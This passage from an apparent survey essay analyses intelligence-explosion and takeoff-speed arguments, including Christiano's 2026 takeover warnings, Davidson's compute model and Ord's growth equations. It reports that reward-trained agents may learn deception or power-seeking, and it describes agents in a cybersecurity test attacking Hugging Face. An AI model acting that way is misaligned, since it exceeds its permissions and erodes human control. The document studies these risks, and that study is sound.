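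Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a related argument about experiments. In his simulations, a more intelligent agent is better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but each test takes just as long. An agent that always chooses the best hypothesis can be at most ten times as fast as one that chooses it a tenth of the time and otherwise chooses at random. The agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, and 9.4 in a digital setting where each test was a hundred times faster. The result depends on agents testing one hypothesis at a time, whereas a million machines with enough laboratories could test many at once.

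These are strong objections to a takeoff in days. They are much weaker against a takeoff in decades, because research that ran ten times as fast would do a century's work in ten years. A bottleneck that only people could clear would threaten the slow version. Luuk also simulated compulsory authorisation for certain steps, which in the digital setting cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. If people held that authority and used it, they might keep control for generations, but a requirement they could waive to save time would offer little protection.

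Physical limits are a weaker objection. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser circuits overheat, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Such limits may well slow growth, but they would protect human relevance only if they stopped machines near human level, and Chalmers sees little reason to think that human thought is close to what physics allows. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) accepts that computation has ultimate limits but says that those set by the available matter are obviously far away.

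### Computing power is not intelligence

Thorstad next argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

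This is a serious problem for anyone who infers an intelligence explosion from faster chips. But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio. Chalmers had already warned that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one.

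Thorstad asks his opponents to name a measure on which performance has consistently grown exponentially. This is a fair request of anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence. The slow version does not need such a measure, because machines that improve at a steady rate can still overtake people within a few years, as in Sandberg's linear takeover.

### The evidence Chalmers and Bostrom offer

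Thorstad then examines the case for rapid growth. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in their ability to design machines led to Turing designing a computer and the average person designing nothing important.

Thorstad calls this the observational argument and makes two objections. First, the example is local because it comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that large returns would continue through many generations. Second, Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers can avoid the second objection by referring only to design ability, but the argument would then require Turing's computer to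 be good at designing computers, which it was not.

Thorstad is right that one example can't support dozens of generations of growth. Chalmers had largely conceded this in 2012, when he wrote that his argument might depend on the proportionality thesis and regretted that no commentator had examined it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, who applied the same reasoning to a "superteacher" who could train even better teachers and so predicted a "teaching explosion". None has happened, presumably because pupils' brains limit what a better teacher can achieve. Whether AI design has a similar limit is an empirical question.

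Bostrom's case uses his ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance. If optimisation power is proportional to the system's intelligence I, everything depends on how recalcitrance R changes:

| Recalcitrance R | Rate of improvement I/R | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/I | I² | infinite at a finite date |
| constant | I | exponential |
| rises as I | constant | linear |
| rises as I² | 1/I | as the square root of time |

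Bostrom bases the first row on history. He supposes that computer systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. If so, each unit of improvement has required less effort as capacity grew. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) considers the opposite case, in which improvements get harder to find as intelligence rises, and concludes that there would then be no explosion. It does not claim to show that this will happen.

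Thorstad answers that research effort on chips was not constant but had to grow eighteenfold, and that capacity is not intelligence. The growth in effort matters less than he suggests. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three millionfold, so even with eighteen times the effort, the research needed for each added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. The effort needed for each percentage gain rose, but Bostrom's formula uses the effort needed for each added unit.

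The second correction is the one that undermines Bostrom's historical argument. If intelligence grows only with the logarithm of capacity, it grew linearly over those 43 years while effort rose eighteenfold, so recalcitrance also rose eighteenfold. The argument therefore fails unless Bostrom can show that intelligence has grown roughly in step with hardware.

He also suggests that an AI might improve quickly by reading the Library of Congress, or that a single insight might produce superintelligence. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the library and is not superintelligent, and that the second suggestion merely restates the hypothesis. His first reply is weak because no one person has read more than a tiny part of the library. Still, neither suggestion is evidence of sustained growth.

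Thorstad thinks slower growth would also make it harder for machines to take control. Rival projects would have time to compete, so a single system would be less likely to dominate. People would have more time to learn about the machines and respond, and later generations might be richer and better informed. This is an advantage over a takeoff in days, but it depends on people acting while their decisions still matter. Rivalry might prevent any one machine from ruling the world, but it could also push every project to give its machines more authority.

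## Christiano's slow takeoff, from 2018 to his warning of 2026

Thorstad's point that slower growth would give people time to respond depends on how slow the growth is. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, became the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, but even his version would bring the fastest economic growth in history. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

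### A doubling in four years before a doubling in one

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that advanced AI would arrive through continuous acceleration rather than a breakthrough within a small group. As a test, he predicted that world output would complete a doubling in some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes this test. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

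If output doubles in n years, it grows on average by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year:

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The world economy has never grown at anything like 19% a year. Hanson's figure for the industrial era was a doubling every 15 years, which is growth of about 5% a year.

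A slow takeoff could also be over quickly. Suppose the annual growth rate starts at 3% and doubles every year, to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%. Output more than doubles in the four years from 6% to 48%, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though growth goes from 3% to 96% in only five years. If the growth rate instead went from 3% to 30% to 300% in successive years, output would rise by 42% in the four years before it quadrupled in a single year, and the takeoff would count as fast.

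The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for historical cases of a fast takeoff on longer timescales, in which output doubled in some period before it had doubled in a period four times as long. The start of farming, around 9000 BC, probably qualifies, since output seems not to have doubled in 24,000 years before then. The records are sparse, but the finding fits Hanson's estimate that the change to farming was abrupt. Farming may therefore be a precedent for a jump in growth, though the jump took thousands of years.

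### Whether a weaker system changes the world first

Christiano inferred that, because it is easier to do something slightly badly than to do it well, somebody would build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI before anybody built the full version. He thought the worse version would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. He gave the example of a system that could increase output by 50% in a year but could not double it. He thought the worse version would probably come years before the full one, rather than months or decades.

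He also argued that the two sides disagree mainly about the period before superintelligence, because both expect enormous change after it. In this sense, a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. In 2021 Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because "sooner" here means relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and the date of that arrival also depends on how capability grows. Suppose one forecaster expects little change until superintelligence appears in 2035, while another expects the economy to accelerate from 2034 and superintelligence to follow in 2040. The second forecast gives people six years' notice but puts the largest changes five years later. A forecaster's view of takeoff speed therefore often affects their timeline too.

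People who expect a jump can reject one half of Christiano's argument, the claim that a slightly worse system would be almost as useful. Astral Codex Ten (2023) gave the example of human evolution, in which lemurs, chimpanzees and Homo erectus all seem to have had roughly similar abilities before Homo sapiens built nuclear weapons and went to the moon. A reader replied that Homo erectus already had stone tools and fire and had spread across Africa and much of Eurasia. Evolution also did not select for the most useful intermediate species, whereas companies have a strong incentive to sell the best system they can build.

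Alternatively, they can accept that weaker systems will come first but deny that these will transform the economy. Firms take years to adopt new tools, and regulators may take longer. Capability could then improve steadily while output hardly changed, until a system appeared that no longer needed people to adopt it. This objection is more serious because it is compatible with everything Christiano says about engineering. Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three by the time of his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky.

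### Davidson's model of 2023

In 2023 Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote a reply to Thorstad, published a model in which takeoff is continuous but takes only a few years. He measured the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. It depends mainly on how much more "effective compute" the second system needs than the first, and on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that is twice as efficient counts as twice the computing power. Dividing the gap by the growth rate gives the length of the takeoff:

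| Case | Gap in effective compute | Growth per year | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 times | 100-fold | about 6 months |
| Median | about 3,000 times | 20-fold | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million times | about 3-fold | about 16 years |

None of these cases includes a jump, and even the longest is shorter than a generation. But the 20% starting point is arbitrary and hard to observe. A reader of Astral Codex Ten expected software to soon let two people do the work of his eight-person team. He asked whether the software would then be doing 75% of the jobs or just making people more productive.

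In the median case, the three years come before human-level AI, so they are not part of D. In an article for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson guessed that less than a year after AI matched human experts at AI research, it could improve enough to overthrow humanity easily. If it improved that fast, D in the control sense would be under a year.

Christiano argues that continuous progress could be so fast partly because training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. He estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations over four months, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. Producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes about 10¹² operations. The same hardware could therefore produce three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens a second each.

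He assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and ten times as much data. Training would take 100 times as much computing power, but running each copy would take only ten times as much. The training hardware could therefore run ten times as many copies with each generation: 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. If his imagined GPT-6 (not the model OpenAI later released under that name) were as good as an average OpenAI researcher, the company could go from hundreds of researchers to tens of millions. Slightly weaker systems would have sped up the work before then, so progress would be continuous. Davidson did not think this was inevitable, because a laboratory could choose not to use its AI in this way.

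One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that the result depends on how easily AI can replace human researchers, a question on which there was no empirical evidence. In the wider economy, machines and workers usually need each other, which creates bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad describes. Another reader pointed out that aircraft went from about 56 km/h to more than three times the speed of sound in about sixty years, then stopped getting faster because of physics and cost. He acknowledged that nobody knows of a similar limit on intelligence. Both objections are reasons to give more weight to the conservative case, but the obstacle would have to be much larger than that case assumes to keep people relevant for generations.

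The model also gave a date for human-level AI, about 2043. Christiano's timeline at that point was similarly long. The Dwarkesh Podcast reported in 2023 that he gave extremely powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* reports that earlier that year he had imagined "something like a year's transition" from AI systems that are "a pretty big deal" to accelerating change.

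### The warning of 2026

By September 2026, Christiano thought the danger was close. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years (Christiano, 2026). He called the evidence very uncertain but thought that, after full automation, the feedback from AI improving AI might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.

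If it was, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. That would be at least 18 times the average pace of those years. He believed the result would be superintelligence.

In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. In a podcast transcript with the host Rob Wiblin, Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wants to stop them is as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Humans would lose relevance in the sense of losing control. He said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years.

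According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), part of his evidence was recent progress on a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. In a year, the share of these jobs that AI systems did acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40%. He also said that AI had made more progress in mathematics during October than in the previous decade. He put the probability of a sustained acceleration of AI progress at about two thirds, up from about even two months earlier, though he had low confidence in the data behind this estimate.

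He argued that something similar to the surge in mathematics could happen in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he conceded machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. This difference matters because researchers may need weeks on thousands of chips to find out whether a new training method works, whereas they can check a proof by reading it.

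Fast progress alone would not make people lose control of AI. Christiano's other reason for concern is that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach them to deceive people or seek power when that brings a higher score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to his and Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

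The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then interviewed Christiano in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Patel describes superintelligence as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano also doubted that developers could currently slow down safely, because someone might steal a powerful system, or the methods for building it, while its owners were holding it back. He wanted laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect those algorithms.

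News reports often ran his estimates together. For example, Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026), a Bulgarian article, led with another figure from the lectures, a chance of "maybe 20%" that misaligned AI would stop people living normally within a year. The estimates concern different events and conditions:

| Source | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September | catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | none | 4% |
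| Christiano, September | catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | none | 15% |
| Christiano and Wiblin, November | AI takeover | not stated | development as fast as possible | about 50% |
| Dir.bg, November | misaligned AI disrupts normal life | 1 year | none | perhaps 20% |
| Patel, November | superintelligence exists | 1 year | no slowdown | about 33% |
| Patel, November | AI takeover | 1 year | none | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

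The one-in-three figure is therefore not his probability of a takeover. His estimate of that risk seems to have risen between September and November, but the last answer is too vague to show by how much.

### What he changed and what he kept

Christiano's timeline has become shorter. In 2023 he gave extremely powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving within about seven years, and in 2026 he gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within one year if nobody slowed down. He told Patel that the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting things to move much more slowly than they did.

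His takeoff forecast also seems to have shortened, though the comparison is harder. In 2018 he expected years between AI that made the economy grow by 50% a year and AI that made it double. In 2026 he described nine years of algorithmic progress in six months. The first claim is about economic output and the second is about research, so both could be true. Before 2026, he had already given a very fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

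He still expects capability to build up through a series of weaker systems. Today's AI helps researchers, a later version replaces them, and the version after that far surpasses them. This requires no secret insight or sudden jump. But his one-year scenario lacks the second half of the 2018 argument, in which the weaker systems transform the world economy before the stronger ones arrive. World output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, and the scenario leaves no time for a four-year boom.

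Christiano's position on the Singularity hypothesis depends on whether it means that humans become irrelevant to AI research or that they lose control of AI. Fully automating AI research would make humans irrelevant to it almost by definition. He puts the odds of losing control at about even if development proceeds at full speed, but he treats that loss as preventable and hopes that governments and companies will do better.

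### What output would and would not register

If superintelligence arrived by November 2027, world output would almost certainly not have doubled in the preceding four years. If output grew 3% in each of the first three years, it would have to grow 83% in the fourth to double. If output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's 2018 test.

But the economy might respond slowly even to superintelligence, since someone would still have to build the factories, robots and power stations. Suppose AI went from human level to superintelligence within months, but output grew by 10% in 2028, 20% in 2029, 35% in 2030 and 50% in 2031, and then doubled in 2032. The takeoff would count as slow under the test, because output would have grown 2.7-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling. Yet AI would have become superintelligent years before there was enough growth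 data to apply the test. And if AI took control in 2027, people would have lost their relevance before growth had accelerated at all.

Large changes in capability can also barely show up in measured output. If people spend half their income on goods AI can make and half on things it cannot, making the first half ten times cheaper reduces the cost of the same basket to 55% of its old price. Making it 10,000 times cheaper reduces the cost to just over 50%. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do hardly affects the total, because most of the total is now spent on things AI cannot make.

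Something like this gap may already be visible. Patel spent part of the interview on why AI revenue growth was slowing when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that AI progress had doubled. Some forecasters now prefer to measure takeoff as the time between two levels of capability, for example from AI that triples research labour to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. That interval is harder to measure than output, but it is closer to what the two sides disagree about. Christiano's test is still useful for asking whether ordinary people and governments will see large economic changes before the most powerful systems arrive.

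### Objections to the 2026 forecast

Some critics object to giving numbers at all. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that seemingly precise probabilities of catastrophe often hide questionable assumptions, and that people should examine how the harm would come about. Christiano agrees that his numbers are subjective and that no model produces them. He describes how the harm could happen, but outsiders can't check why he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from a half to two thirds.

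Two sites have raised points about Christiano's warnings that don't bear on whether the feedback loop exists. According to Infobae, the technology site Gizmodo noted that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, but thought it would be cynical to leave the matter there. Dir.bg reports a complaint from Futurism that his warnings are hard to reconcile with his seat on OpenAI's board.

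In September, before the lectures, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign of acceleration, but METR's November report disputes this. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, the feedback may be too weak to produce nine years of progress in six months.

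Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* cites the AI researcher Gary Marcus's earlier view that there is no credible scenario for extinction in the near term. This counts only partly against Christiano, because his definition of a takeover does not require anyone to die.

Others accept the danger but disagree about how likely it is. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the new forecasts, puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and expresses concern that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion recorded by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is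 2040, so he disagrees with Christiano mainly about H. Erdil and Kokotajlo still agreed that a 20% chance within about two years was high enough to need a plan.

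## Mathematical models of AI research that speeds itself up

Christiano and his critics disagree about whether AI can speed up AI research enough to overcome diminishing returns. Economists and AI researchers have used equations to identify the quantities the answer depends on, but the equations don't resolve the disagreement.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A be some measure of AI capability. A simple model of AI that contributes to its own improvement is

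dA/dt = kA^p,

where dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, k sets the overall pace, and p is the strength of the feedback. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year:

| p | A after 1 year | after 1.5 years | after 1.9 years | after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

With p = 0.5, doubling A raises the rate of progress by only 41%, so each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so A grows exponentially. With p = 1.5, doubling A makes progress 2.8 times as fast, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the model has a finite-time singularity at two years.

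Like Sandberg, Ord (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite progress. The equation would stop fitting at some point, just as exponential growth stops describing bacteria when they run out of food, but A could grow by many orders of magnitude before then.

According to Ord, computer scientists used equations like this long before the recent papers by economists. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, which dates from 1985, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A, so the rate of progress is proportional to A² and p is 2. Moravec later showed that computing speed can grow to infinity in a finite time without doubling in each generation. If the first generation takes two years and the nth is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 0.5, 0.22 and 0.125 years, and infinitely many of them fit into 3.3 years. If the nth generation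 is only n times as fast, they take 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years, and the total grows without limit.

### From economic growth to AI research

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β).

For AI research, A is usually the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work a unit of computing power yields. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises.

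AI changes this because better software supplies more labour. If AI does all the research on a stock of computing power C, then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

With C fixed, this is the first equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when

r = λ/β > 1.

Here r is the returns to research. (Ord's paper uses the letter r for the exponent p.)

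Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r is 1.2. When A doubles, the extra labour raises the growth rate by 52%, and the harder problems then cut it by 29%. The net rise is 7%, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 11% more time than the last.

Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether the model has a singularity, but it matters less to the Singularity hypothesis. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take 22 months with r = 1.2 and 50 months with r = 0.8. In both cases software becomes a thousand times as efficient within about four years. Evidence that r is slightly below 1 would therefore be only weak evidence that D is long.

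Ord points out that these equations describe an explosion in the amount of labour rather than in intelligence. He thinks they may give a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors cleverer.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both grow exponentially, r is the ratio of their growth rates. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his own estimate with those of Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Eth and Davidson. He also includes two from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for the research organisation Epoch AI.

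| Source | Field or data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | cost of running AI, laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none | 1–4 |

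Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and that estimate relies on a flawed measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language processing, but language models also depend on ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision.

They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training improved about threefold. They give computing power two thirds of the weight and estimate r at about 0.96, roughly half the estimate from papers. This method leaves out academic research, so the true r would be higher if academic inputs grew more slowly than OpenAI's.

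Ho and Whitfill also doubt that Jones's equation would still apply during an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply that number by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation has no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, when in fact they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

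### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the models so far, any growth that is faster than exponential leads to a finite-time singularity. Ord shows that this is a consequence of using powers of A. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A,

where the logarithm is the natural one. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A is about 7 after one year, 170 after two, 1.1 million after three and 3 × 10¹⁶ after four. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve, yet it is finite at every date. This is the double exponential growth that Kurzweil preferred to a singularity.

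The general test is to add up the time that each small increase in A takes. If growth follows dA/dt = f(A), the total time to reach infinity is

∫ dA / f(A),

taken from the starting value of A upwards. For the example with p = 1.5, the total is two years, as in the table. For A log A, the total has no limit.

Ord suggests that such growth might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they benefit a little from one another's work. He thinks this is possible, but that duplicated effort or harder problems could easily prevent it. His main reason for expecting growth without a singularity is instead the time each round of improvement takes.

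### How long each round takes

Equations like Jones's treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a new model can't help design its successor until someone has trained and tested it. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. He proves that a finite-time singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and capability to grow without limit over successive generations.

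Suppose the first four generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each doubles the AI's ability. The table compares what happens if generation times keep halving with what happens if no generation can take less than a month.

| Generation | Length, no floor | Finished, no floor | Length, one-month floor | Finished, one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | month 12 | 12 months | month 12 |
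| 2 | 6 months | month 18 | 6 months | month 18 |
| 3 | 3 months | month 21 | 3 months | month 21 |
| 4 | 1.5 months | month 22.5 | 1.5 months | month 22.5 |
| 5 | 23 days | month 23.25 | 1 month | month 23.5 |
| 10 | 17 hours | 17 hours before month 24 | 1 month | month 28.5 |
| 20 | 1 minute | 1 minute before month 24 | 1 month | month 38.5 |

Without a minimum time per generation, infinitely many generations finish before month 24, and ability goes to infinity. This would happen even if each generation added only one unit of ability instead of doubling it. But the twentieth generation would have to design, train and test its successor in 30 seconds.

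The floor rules out a mathematical singularity, however large the gain from each generation. From the fourth generation on, ability doubles every month. But the floor hardly delays the kind of change the Singularity hypothesis is about, since the system becomes a thousand times as capable only four and a half months later than it would without the floor.

The shortest possible loop currently seems to be longer than a month for some kinds of progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that training a leading model takes about three months, though developers can improve a trained model much faster. Ord doubts that these quicker improvements could continue for long without a new model. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the loop, continue exponentially at a much faster pace, and finally level off. He also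 warns that a tenfold speedup of human research could be dangerous even if growth never accelerated again.

His results make it harder to recognise an explosion in advance. Capability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on would still be finite at every date. A past estimate of r above 1 is some evidence of a coming explosion, but it can't show that returns will stay high or that generation times will keep falling.

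The choice of measure can also produce an infinity. If a system's error rate falls from one task in ten to one in a hundred and then to zero, the average number of tasks between errors goes from ten to a hundred to infinity. The system has become perfectly reliable at those tasks, not infinitely intelligent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is a somewhat similar measure. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

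### Whether computing power limits research

In the equations above, more AI labour can make up for a shortage of anything else. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and in a software explosion the amount of hardware is fixed. The outcome depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, firms use σ% more computing power per worker.

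When σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that an explosion still occurs if r > 1. When σ is below 1, research effort has a limit that adding labour cannot raise. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works out an example equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

A 30-fold speed-up could still make D short. With equal weights on labour and compute, the same formula gives a maximum speed-up of fourfold if σ is two thirds and twofold if σ is one half. A bottleneck therefore counts against the Singularity hypothesis only if σ is well below 1, and even then more hardware would raise the maximum.

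Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and compared each company's compute per employee with its wages and the price of compute.

The two specifications gave opposite results. The first uses raw computing power as the input. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, companies used much more of it per employee, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour is useless without more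 experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between the two specifications. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that in every year, every company spent a third as much on it as on training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second specification because, as they acknowledge, it makes the number of large experiments essentially constant. The first specification is also fragile. Its estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they changed how they calculated compute prices.

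Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case of σ = 1, where extra labour always helps, but helps less when compute is scarce. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, which cuts the effective value of r by two thirds. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates fall below 1 too. Values below 1 rule out self-sustaining acceleration, though progress can still be fast, as the example of ten doublings showed.

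The predictions of these models depend heavily on whether researchers can learn what works in large models from experiments on small ones. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and counting the useful algorithms they find. They admit that a test at the largest scale would need enough compute to train a leading model, which few organisations have.

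### Capable AI and cheap AI

The standard equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli illustrates this problem using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, not more capable.

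An explosion requires AI to be both efficient and able to do a large enough share of research tasks. If AI became extremely efficient but could do only half the tasks, the people doing the other half would limit progress. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks can substitute for one another, research output could never exceed about six times what the human staff would produce alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. Thorstad's tenfold limit for an algorithm in which one tenth can't be sped up is the extreme case, where tasks can't substitute for one another at all.

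If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the same stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks, so the total supply of AI labour never grows. Progress then slows because ideas get harder to find.

Tadepalli calculates the returns on efficiency by combining several estimates of how fast AI has become cheaper to train or run at a fixed level of performance. Together, they give an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates is 1.07, barely enough for an explosion.

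Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He estimates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to software rather than extra compute. He estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

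He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges of uncertainty. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, and in 80%, efficiency was the weaker of the two. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on historical data.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. The pooled estimates of this rate differ enormously. In one, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. Another, which includes only improvements that help models of every size, is a gain of about 2.6-fold over eleven years. Better data on this rate would be more useful than another simulation with the same inputs.

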